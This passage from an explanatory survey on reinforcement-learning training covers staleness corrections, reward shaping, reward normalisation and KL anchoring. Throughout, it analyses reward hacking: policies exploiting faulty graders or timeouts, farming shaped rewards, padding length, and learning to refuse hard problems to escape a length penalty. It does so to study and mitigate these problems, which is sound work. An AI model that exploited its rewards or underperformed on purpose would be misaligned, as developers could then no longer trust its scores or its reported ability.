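(π_prox / π_behav) · min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), with r = π_θ / π_prox

Here π_behav is the policy that generated the data, π_prox is a recent policy and π_θ is the policy being trained. Suppose they assign probabilities of 0.10, 0.16 and 0.17 to a successful action. Ordinary PPO compares 0.17 with 0.10, gets a ratio of 1.7 and stops reinforcing the action, even though the policy has barely changed recently. Decoupled PPO compares 0.17 with 0.16, so it keeps reinforcing the action, with a weight of 0.16/0.10 = 1.6.

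Hilton and colleagues tested this on 16 Procgen games, which have program-generated levels. Even slightly stale data hurt ordinary PPO. Decoupled PPO lost little performance until the data was about eight rounds (more than 500,000 game steps) old.

The language-model training library verl implements decoupled PPO, as Li explains in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*. Doing so takes an extra pass through the network to compute the recent policy's probabilities. A method called A-3PO approximates them instead:

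log π_prox = α · log π_behav + (1 − α) · log π_θ, with α = 1 / max(1, τ)

where τ is the staleness. For fresh data the anchor is the policy that generated it, and for older data the anchor moves towards the current policy. In tests with simulated delays, *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that A-3PO had the best average results on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but that training collapsed on one with 8 billion. That paper proposes a competing method.

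Rollouts can also become stale after they are finished. AReaL, another asynchronous system, keeps rollouts in a pool, and different parts of one rollout may come from different versions of the policy. *Relax* (2026) reports a speedup of up to 2.77 times for AReaL. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) proposes discarding rollouts from such a pool when their staleness exceeds a limit that depends on how full the pool is.

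### When the software disagrees with itself

In language-model training, the policy that generates text can differ from the one being trained even without a delay. Developers usually generate text with one program and train with another, each optimized for speed at its own task. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that the two programs can compute significantly different token probabilities from identical parameters. A run that looks synchronous is therefore learning from text generated, in effect, by a slightly different policy. Truncated importance weights improved training here too.

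Long answers make these corrections difficult. In Li's example, the two policies' probabilities differ by a factor of 1.1 per token. The combined ratio is about 2.6 over 10 tokens, but about 13,780 over 100 tokens. If the trainer discards answers whose ratio exceeds some limit, it keeps the short answer and drops the long one, even if each step is equally good. The model can then learn to reason briefly even though the reward does not favour brevity. Li proposes using the average ratio per token, which is 1.1 in both cases.

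In this case, changing the reward function would not fix what is making the answers shorter, although a developer who saw the trend might suspect that the function favours short answers.

### Which links to games have documentary support

Wu, Wang and colleagues call IMPALA the work most closely related to their own and cite OpenAI Five as an earlier large system. Hilton and colleagues, all at OpenAI, cite the Dota project's trouble with staleness as a reason for their experiments, and Li credits Hilton and colleagues' paper for the method in verl. The path from games to verl is therefore well documented. *Laminar* (2025), another asynchronous system for language models, cites the Dota paper, but that alone doesn't show that its developers took any particular design from it.

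Other similarities may come from solving the same problem independently. LlamaRL splits long answers into pieces and finishes them in later rounds, much as OpenAI Five's workers sent data from unfinished games. Wu, Wang and colleagues credit the idea of splitting answers this way to the developers of the Kimi language models.

### Collapse under high staleness

Capping the weights does not always keep training stable. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using rollouts up to 10 updates old. They used the truncated correction that had delayed collapse longest in earlier tests, but reward and accuracy on new problems still fell abruptly.

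They trace the collapse to a few rollouts dominating each update. Their measure is the effective sample size:

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Eight rollouts with equal weights have an effective sample size of 8. If one has a weight of 8 and the other seven have weights of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 2, so the update is almost as noisy as one from a batch of two. In the experiments, the effective sample size fell shortly before the reward did.

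Huang and colleagues' method, VCPO, reduces the learning rate, or size of each update, when the effective sample size falls. In the example above, it would roughly halve the learning rate. VCPO also changes the expected reward in the advantage calculation to reduce noise from the most influential rollouts. Training remained stable with rollouts up to 128 updates old, although the gain in speed levelled off by 10 updates. On a task with tool use and rollouts at most two updates old, VCPO matched synchronous training on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition (27.8% against 26.7%) and used 169 GPU hours instead of 420.

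Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, studied the learning rate more directly. They trained small Llama models with GRPO and no special correction for staleness, and varied the number of updates between refreshes of the policy that generates rollouts. The highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to this number, so doubling the interval from 8 to 16 updates would roughly halve it.

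In runs that collapsed, the time until collapse was also inversely proportional to the learning rate. Halving the rate may therefore make a run stable, or it may only double the time before the run collapses. Song and colleagues warn that a longer period of rising reward is not evidence that the problem is gone.

These results also show why a staleness limit from one system is a poor guide for another. In OpenAI Five, staleness of eight versions, or 256 gradient steps, slowed learning, while Huang and colleagues saw a collapse at 10. The two systems differed in learning rate, network and task.

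### Consequences for reward exploitation

These experiments measured speed, stability and performance, not how often models exploited their rewards. What they imply for exploitation is therefore an inference.

A faster system mainly lets developers apply more optimisation in the same time. In the earlier worked example, a rare exploit needed 99 steps to become as common as honest attempts. At the speeds Meta measured for its largest model, 99 steps would take about 17.5 hours with the synchronous system and 1.6 hours with LlamaRL. The number of steps is illustrative, but a tenfold speedup would leave less time to notice any exploit that spreads at the same rate per step. Gao and colleagues' overoptimization curves depend on how far the policy has moved rather than on how long training takes, so speed matters only if developers use it to train further or check less often.

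Methods that stabilize training, such as VCPO, also let a run with a wrong reward continue for longer. A collapse is easy to see because the reward falls, and someone usually has to intervene. Exploitation raises the reward, so an alarm for collapses will not catch it.

Truncated importance weights might slow the spread of an exploit, but they offer little protection. Suppose the probability of an exploit has risen from 0.1% to 0.8% since the rollouts were generated. Full correction would give each example a weight of 8. A cap of 2 would cut that weight to a quarter, but it would do the same to a rare correct solution whose probability had risen as much.

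Larger systems also have more parts that can fail while a rollout is being scored. For example, a test server might record a pass whenever a program runs past its time limit. The policy can't exploit this if the timeouts come at random from overloading, but it can learn to write slow programs if those also cause timeouts. Faults in the infrastructure around a task can therefore matter as much as faults in the scoring rule. Hardened graders remove some of these faults.

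The same infrastructure can make repairs easier. OpenAI Five's central store held the information needed to stop and restart training, and the team reversed surgeries and settings that failed. If language-model developers keep old copies of the policy, record every rollout and number each version of the grader, they can find when an exploit first appeared and return to a copy from before it spread.

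The worked example suggests why returning to an early copy of the policy may be better than continuing to train the current one. Suppose the developer repairs the grader at step 99, so that the exploit earns nothing and honest attempts still earn 0.3 on average. The odds of the exploit then fall by about 3% per step, and the exploit takes 230 steps to become as rare as it was at the start. In an early copy, the exploit is already that rare, but using the copy discards anything else the policy has learned since.

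In asynchronous systems, rollouts that the old grader scored may still be in the pool after the repair. They will continue to reinforce the exploit unless the developer rescores or discards them. In OpenAI Five, such data would have been only a minute or two old.

OpenAI Five's setup changed many times during training, which left it weaker than Rerun, an agent trained only on the final setup. A language model might similarly retain habits from an earlier, faulty reward, which is a reason to consider training from scratch when an exploit has been present for most of a run. However, the Dota team did not test whether this applies to exploits, and starting over is worthwhile only if the developers have found the fault in the reward.

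## Shaping, clipping and normalising the reward

When a task takes thousands of steps, a policy rewarded only for finishing may train for a long time without receiving any reward. Designers therefore often add intermediate rewards for signs of progress, which is called reward shaping. Each added reward is another proxy, and a policy can sometimes get more reward by collecting it repeatedly ("farming" it) than by finishing the task.

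*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent that had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent got a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. Klassen's teaching slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote the paper's account of the result, in which the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar risk with a robot footballer, which may earn more reward from touching the ball than from scoring.

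### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. They proved that any policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

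This is because the extra rewards cancel. Over a rollout of T steps, their discounted sum is γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), since every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total therefore depends only on the first state, the last state and T, not on the route between the two states.

Suppose a cyclist rides from A to B to C, and from C can either enter the goal or return to A. Entering the goal gives a reward of 100, every other move gives a reward of −1, and rewards are not discounted. The designer could add an ordinary bonus of 3 for each move forward, or assign A, B and C potentials of 0, 3 and 6.

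| Move | Ordinary bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | +3 | +3 |
| B to C | +3 | +3 |
| C back to A | 0 | −6 |
| Whole lap | +6 | 0 |
| Whole lap, after the cost of three moves | +3 | −3 |

With the ordinary bonus, every lap earns 3 points, so the cyclist gains by putting off the goal for as long as possible. A lap loses 3 points with potentials, the same as without shaping, so the best policy is to ride straight to the goal.

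In tasks of limited length, the guarantee holds only if every state in which a rollout can end has a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. Otherwise, a cyclist whose time ran out at C would keep the 6 points.

Designers often use simpler bonuses. Rewarding a milestone only once prevents the policy from collecting the bonus repeatedly, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that it can still change which route the policy takes. Ng and colleagues showed that any added reward without the potential-based form can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful robotics projects have nevertheless used rewards that aren't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

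The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping won't change which policy is best under the original reward, even if that reward is wrong. In CoastRunners, the original reward was the points, so circling in the lagoon would still have been a better policy than finishing the race. The theorem is about the best policy, which training may never find. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates of future reward. A potential is therefore like a first guess, which can speed up learning if it is good and slow it down if it is bad.

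### Clipped scores in Atari

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a cruder change to the reward. When training its early Atari agents, DeepMind replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. This let it use the same learning rate for every game, even though scores vary greatly between games. The paper warns that the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

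van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, explain what this distorts. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, but the agent gets a reward of 1. If a pellet is worth 10 points, two pellets give the agent twice the reward of that ghost for a small fraction of the points. Clipping therefore trains the agent to score often rather than to score highly, which sometimes leads to quite different behaviour. It opens up a new exploit, farming small rewards, in games whose own scores might have been perfectly good objectives.

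Clipping still worked well on Atari. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) attributes this to the design of the games, because in many of them an agent does well by collecting as many rewards as possible, whatever their size. Clipping may not work as well in environments without this property.

van Hasselt and colleagues' alternative, Pop-Art, leaves the rewards alone and rescales what the value network learns to predict. It replaces each target Y with (Y − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation. When these estimates change, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in real points stay the same. The agent then learns on a convenient scale without a change in its objective.

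*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) tested this by adding Pop-Art to IMPALA and training a single agent on 57 Atari games. With clipped rewards, the agent's median score was 110% of human performance, compared with about 60% for IMPALA alone. With unclipped rewards, it was 101%, compared with close to 0% for IMPALA alone. Pop-Art could therefore solve the problem of scale that clipping had been used for, without distorting the reward. Later agents, including Agent57, mostly used a different method, which compresses large values, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

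### OpenAI Five's shaped reward

OpenAI's Dota 2 team paid its agent for many events that players consider good. Berner and colleagues say they modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but that its guarantees "do not apply here". These are some of its terms:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
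| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | The hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | The hero |

The reward for a kill is negative because a kill also brings gold and experience, and the team thought these already rewarded kills too much.

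Some reward terms resemble potentials more than others. A hero loses reward when its health falls and gets it back when it heals, so repeatedly getting hurt and healing earns roughly nothing. The reward for gold is less like a potential, because the hero keeps it after spending the gold.

In one of three adjustments to these rewards, the researchers subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's reward, so that one side's gain was the other's loss. Without this, two copies of the agent in self-play could both have raised their rewards by collecting gold and never attacking.

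The team also reduced every reward except the one for winning or losing as the game went on, multiplying it by

0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the game began. Heroes become much more powerful during a game and collect more rewards near the end, so training would otherwise have concentrated on the late game. After 45 minutes the factor is about 0.1. A barracks is then worth 0.6, while a win is still worth 5.

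The last adjustment, called team spirit, shares rewards among the five heroes:

r_i = (1 − τ) · ρ_i + τ · ρ̄

Here ρ_i is the reward hero i earned, ρ̄ is the team's average and τ is the level of team spirit. If one of the five heroes earns 10 and the others nothing, the average is 2. With τ = 0.3, the first hero gets 7.6 and each of the others 0.6. With τ = 1, everyone gets 2, so no hero gains by taking gold that a teammate could use better. However, full sharing makes it harder to learn which hero's actions helped. In tests early in training, τ = 0 worked best at first, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon did better. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1.0 over OpenAI Five's training.

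At one stage, the agents tended to move as a group of five along one of the three paths, or lanes, between the bases. This earned more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. The researchers then assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalised them for leaving, but a later test showed little benefit.

The team also ran a small experiment in which the reward depended only on winning or losing. The agent learned much more slowly and played worse at the start of games, but it reached a skill rating of 155, well above a hand-written program's rating of 100. At that scale, shaping made learning faster but wasn't essential.

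### Normalised and bounded reward-model scores

OpenAI Five's developers also divided rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes a similar practice in language models, where developers commonly normalise reward-model scores for stability. The usual formula is (r − μ)/s, where r is the score, μ the mean score and s the standard deviation. This changes the scale of the scores but not the relative gaps between them, so an answer that exploits the reward model keeps its advantage.

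Bounding the score reduces that advantage. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a method called Preference as Reward (PAR):

r_RL = σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score for the policy's answer, and r_ref is its score for a reference answer from the starting model. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the policy's answer to the reference answer.

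Suppose an honest answer scores 2 points above the reference, and an answer that exploits an error scores 10 above it. With raw scores, moving from the reference to the honest answer gains 2 points, and moving from there to the exploit gains another 8. With PAR, the reference scores 0.50, the honest answer 0.88 and the exploit almost exactly 1, so the first move gains 0.38 and the second only 0.12.

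Fu and colleagues compared several methods by training Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO. They then used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's. The win rates below are corrected for answer length, and 50% means no improvement.

| Method | Reward used in training | Win rate | Answer length (starting model = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged score | r | 0.1% | 2.2 |
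| Standardising | (r − μ)/s | 0.03% | 3.5 |
| Clipping | r, held between μ − s and μ + s | 0% | 3.4 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − r_ref), with a high reference | 47.6% | 1.7 |
| Min-max | r, rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| PAR | σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% | 1.3 |

Clipping also bounds the reward, but it failed completely, probably because the limits depended on the running average and so rose with the policy's scores.

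In further tests, training on raw scores eventually drove the win rate of the larger Gemma2-9B to zero, while training with PAR remained stable. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward. Fu and colleagues also report that PAR does little to improve the best version of the model during training. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training.

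PAR also helped less with GRPO. Fu and colleagues think this is because much of PAR's benefit comes from stabilising the value network, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also undo PAR's compression of the scores. If half a group of answers is honest and half uses the exploit in the example above, the advantages are −1 and +1 whether the scores are raw or bounded.

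Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) proposed the log-sigmoid method in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They consider two answers that would beat a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. Training on raw scores, with a KL penalty of weight 1, multiplies the probability of the second answer relative to the first by about 10, while training on log-sigmoid scores multiplies it by only 1.01. In their own RLHF experiments, the transformed scores gave better results than raw ones at the same distance from the starting model. The method did much less well in Fu and colleagues' comparison, which suggests that its performance depends on the setup.

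Their method also addresses an exploit that arises when developers add up several rewards, such as those for helpfulness and harmlessness, and an excellent score on one offsets a poor score on another. For example, one answer might have a 90% chance of beating the reference on each measure, while another has a 99% chance on one but only 45% on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but after the log-sigmoid transformation, training favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8.

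Bounding gives the policy little incentive to improve once its answers reliably beat the reference, because they already earn nearly the maximum reward. This is a problem when the reference is poor. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) applies a similar bound to image generators and uses the scores of real examples to set the level at which the reward flattens. None of these formulas corrects the reward model's ranking, so a bad answer that it ranks highest stays highest. Wang, Tian and colleagues conclude in their survey that reshaped rewards cannot withstand very aggressive optimisation and need to be combined with limits on how far the policy moves.

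### Length penalties

Reward models often prefer longer answers, and in Fu and colleagues' experiment, training on raw scores more than doubled their length. The simplest remedy is to charge for length:

r′ = r − λL

where L is the number of tokens and λ is the price of each. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) builds a weighted length term into the training method itself.

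If the length penalty's weight λ is too low, padding still raises the reward, and if it is too high, leaving out useful material does. On hard problems, the penalty can also teach a model to give up. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, each 1,000 tokens subtracts 0.1, and an attempt takes 2,000 tokens and succeeds 15% of the time. The attempt earns −0.05 on average, so a one-line refusal, which earns almost zero, is better. The language models in Island Navigation similarly learned to walk into the water, which let them escape a penalty on each step. Applying the length penalty only to correct answers would remove the incentive to refuse, because an attempt would then earn 0.12 on average.

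Another approach is to remove the preference for length from the reward model. ODIN trains a reward model with two outputs, one that tracks length and one meant to be independent of it, and uses only the second in reinforcement learning. When Fu and colleagues tested ODIN in their comparison, the answers grew to four times the length of the starting model's, and the win rate fell to zero. An output that is independent of length in the reward model's training data may still reward something that long answers contain.

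*Length Value Model* (2026) uses predictions of length as a potential. This gives the model feedback at every token without directly rewarding short answers, because the extra rewards cancel over the whole answer. For the same reason, the method can't correct a reward model that prefers long answers. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) object more generally that length penalties deal with verbosity but miss other exploits, such as gaming software tests.

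### Rewards for each step of reasoning

An outcome reward scores only the final answer, so it can reinforce invalid reasoning that happens to reach the right result. A process reward model scores each step instead. If p_k is the score of step k, the simplest versions of the two rewards are

Outcome: R = 1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0

Process: R = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n

The scores can come from human labels. Yang and colleagues describe PRM800K, a dataset for which people labelled every step of many solutions. A cheaper method is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it gets the right answer. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that these automatic labels are often worse than human ones. A model can still reach the right answer after a bad step, either by luck or by correcting itself.

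Adding up step scores also brings back the problem of the circling bicycle. If each valid step earns 0.9, a five-step solution earns 4.5, and a model that states every step twice earns 9. Potential-based shaping removes this incentive. Suppose the process model estimates the chance of reaching the right answer as 0.3 at the start, then 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 after three steps. Rewarding changes in the estimate gives 0.2, 0 and 0.4, so the second step earns nothing because it leaves the estimate unchanged. When the solution ends, the potential returns to zero, which subtracts 0.9, and the outcome reward adds 1 if the answer is correct. The total is 0.7 for a correct answer and −0.3 for a wrong one, regardless of the process model's estimates for the steps in between.

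With this protection, the total reward depends only on the outcome, so it no longer discourages invalid reasoning that reaches the right answer. To discourage such reasoning, a process reward must be able to change which solution scores best, but a policy can then exploit the process reward's errors.

Some recent methods divide up an existing reward instead of adding a new one. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) splits a reward model's score among the parts of an answer according to their contribution, so that the shares add up to the original score. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) assigns reward to whole turns of a conversation, because feedback on single tokens is often noisy and prone to overfitting. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead adds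 a new reward, a shaping function learned from a range of prompts. Ng and colleagues' guarantee covers such a function only if it is potential-based.

Dividing a reward more finely helps a policy learn which actions led to reward, but it doesn't correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. In Çağatan and Zhao's gridworld experiments, crediting individual moves did not stop models from taking the forbidden shortcut.

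### OpenAI's goblins

A reward for style caused a more visible problem at OpenAI. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how successive models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but the habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

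ChatGPT then offered a "Nerdy" personality, with instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was therefore nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions to be playful explained part of the difference.

OpenAI compared answers from training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward for encouraging the Nerdy personality favoured answers that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The developers wanted a playful style, but the reward had come to favour particular words that often went with it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar error in a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

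The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward makes the words more common, some of the resulting answers become examples for supervised training, and the model then uses the words even more readily. A search of the supervised training data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics too.

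Bounding the reward would not have fixed this, since the goblin answers would still have scored higher. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The creatures appeared more often in its answers than in GPT-5.4's, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of them.

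## Keeping the model close to a trusted starting point

A proxy reward is usually most reliable for the kind of behaviour its designers had in mind. Developers can therefore penalise a policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is normally a multiple of the KL divergence between the two policies.

### Human play as an anchor in AlphaStar

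Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The program first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. It then improved through reinforcement learning, with a penalty whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the imitating policy.

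The penalty was meant to help AlphaStar explore. An agent that fights well with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, and random exploration will almost never produce the thousands of steps needed to build aircraft and use them well. Staying close to human play kept such strategies in the agent's repertoire. In a simplified test, an agent that started from the imitating policy but trained without the penalty reached an Elo rating of 1,020, and adding the penalty raised this to 1,400. AlphaStar's main reward was the result of the match, so it needed little protection against a faulty reward.

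### How RLHF got its anchor

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) had already used a similar penalty in *Sequence Tutor*. They started with a network that had learned to write melodies from examples, but whose tunes wandered, and rewarded it for following rules of music theory. Because handwritten rewards "cannot be fully trusted", they also penalised it for diverging from a frozen copy of the original network. They took the idea from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward while staying close to a prior policy.

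*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to chatbots. The chatbots learned from a fixed collection of conversations, with rewards for signs that the user was happy, such as positive sentiment and long chats. A model that cannot try out new replies tends to overestimate the reward for replies that are rare in its data. The penalty kept the chatbots close to replies to which a pretrained model gave a high probability.

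A few months later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined the penalty with a reward model and PPO to train GPT-2. They cite both papers by Jaques and colleagues as the source of their KL constraint. They wanted it to keep the model's answers varied and within the range where the reward model was valid. In one task, people judged only whether a story continuation was cheerful or vivid, and the penalty was also meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

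The penalty that keeps an RLHF model close to its starting point therefore came from earlier work on sequence models, not from AlphaStar. Ziegler and colleagues' paper came out in September 2019, and Google DeepMind (2019) announced the full AlphaStar results on 30 October. Vinyals and colleagues cite different predecessors for their penalty, two papers on training one network to imitate others. The two lines of work do share some more distant predecessors. For example, the 2019 chatbot paper describes trust region policy optimization, the forerunner of PPO, as a form of KL control.

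### The objective and its solution

With the penalty, training maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, π_ref is the reference policy and β is the price of moving away from it. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, trainers often charge the penalty token by token:

β · (log π(token) − log π_ref(token))

When β is 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.5 under the policy and 0.1 under the reference model receives a penalty of 0.1 × ln 5, or about 0.16. Lambert gives 0.01 to 0.1 as a typical range for β. He notes that PPO implementations subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts it in a separate term of the loss.

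Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted β automatically to bring the policy to a chosen distance from the reference. β rose by up to 2% per update when the policy was too far away and fell by up to 2% when it was too close.

If the policy could take any form, the best one would be

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as updating a belief, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. When an answer earns a high reward through an exploit, the evidence is false, but the formula raises the answer's probability just as it would if the reward were deserved.

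Korbak and colleagues also give a reason to use the penalty even when the reward is perfect. Without it, the best policy always gives the single highest-scoring answer, which doesn't help someone who wants ten different poems.

Only the ratio r/β appears in the formula, so values of β from different systems are hard to compare. Tulu 3 gives 10 points for a correct answer, so a β of 0.1 is as weak there as a β of 0.01 would be with a reward of 1.

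### How much exploitation the anchor allows

Consider again the policy that answers very hard problems either honestly, for an average reward of 0.3, or with an exploit that always earns 1. Success at an honest attempt is luck, and the reference policy uses the exploit with a probability of 0.001. The formula gives the final odds of the exploit against an honest attempt as

(0.001 / 0.999) × exp((1 − 0.3) / β)

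The table also shows how many training steps it takes for the exploit to become as common as honest attempts. These counts use the same update rule as before, with the penalty subtracted from the reward.

| β | Steps to even odds | Final share of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no anchor) | 99 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 136 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 430 | 52% |
| 0.2 | Never | 3% |

A policy that always used the exploit would have a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, from the reference. It would gain 0.7 in reward and incur a penalty of 6.9β. The gain and the penalty are nearly equal when β is 0.1, which is why modest changes in β around that value make such a difference.

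The anchor slows the exploit because the penalty grows as the exploit becomes more common. But the exploit still gets a higher reward than an honest attempt, so its final share is above 0.1% for any value of β. The penalty also measures only how unusual an answer is, not whether it is wrong. If the policy found a good new method with a reference probability of 0.001 and a reward of 1, a β of 0.2 would hold its share to 3% as well.

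Staying close to the reference policy offers less protection when that policy is itself untrustworthy. If the reference policy already used the exploit 5% of the time, the trained policy would use it 64% of the time with β = 0.2, instead of 3%.

Ziegler and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The original model sometimes copied from the text. After training with the penalty, it copied 98% of the sentences in its news summaries and 71% of those in its Reddit summaries. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, perhaps because copying is quick to check for. Copying also had benefits, since 29 of the 30 news summaries the researchers checked were accurate.

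The formula preserves the odds between answers with equal rewards, so the exploit stays rare if the policy can learn which answers are correct. The exploit also stayed rare in the earlier example without an anchor.

Real training can differ from this prediction because a network uses the same parameters for every prompt. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a grader that also accepted one particular wrong answer to each. Before training, the wrong answers made up 12.8% of what the grader accepted, and the formula predicts that this share stays the same. The share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, because training on the other 63 problems discouraged that answer. When all the problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16.0%, though it varied widely between runs. With a learning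 rate three times as high, it rose by 60 percentage points.

### A limit on distance and a limit on speed

PPO's clipping also restrains the policy, but it compares the new policy with the one that generated the latest batch, whereas the KL penalty compares it with a fixed reference. If an exploit's probability started at 0.1% and rose by 20% every round, which PPO's usual clip allows, it would pass 50% after 35 rounds. By then the KL penalty would subtract more than 6β from the reward each time the policy used the exploit.

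Still, limiting how fast the policy changes may help. Gao and colleagues point out that PPO's limit on each update also affects how far the policy eventually moves. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they could not explain why.

### Early stopping

Developers can also limit the model's distance from its starting point by ending training early. In the worked example, this has exactly the same effect as penalizing that distance. Training for 50 steps without a penalty multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(3.5), as does training to the end with β = 0.2. Stopping after 100 steps matches β = 0.1, and stopping after 200 matches β = 0.05.

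Gao and colleagues found much the same with real reward models. When they varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not improve it at any given distance. The penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, so they turned it off in their other experiments. They warn that the result may depend on the training settings.

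Early stopping avoids the memory and computation that a reference model needs. But the proxy reward keeps rising during exploitation, so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop. They need another measure, such as human ratings or hidden tests, and have to apply it often enough to catch its peak. In the loophole experiment by Deng and colleagues, the peak came before the policy had seen all its training data once. Stopping also ends all learning, even if the policy is exploiting only one type of task and still improving legitimately on the others.

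### Why many reasoning models have a weak anchor or none

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. The penalty slows training, and developers of reasoning models often want a policy that behaves very differently from the original. Moving far from the original is also less risky with rule-based rewards. A reward model may be unreliable for answers unlike those it learned from, but a program that compares a final number with the known solution works equally well on any answer in the right format.

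Ackermann and colleagues tested the penalty on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using two sizes of Qwen2.5. The reward came from either a rule or a small language model acting as a judge. The table shows true accuracy on new problems.

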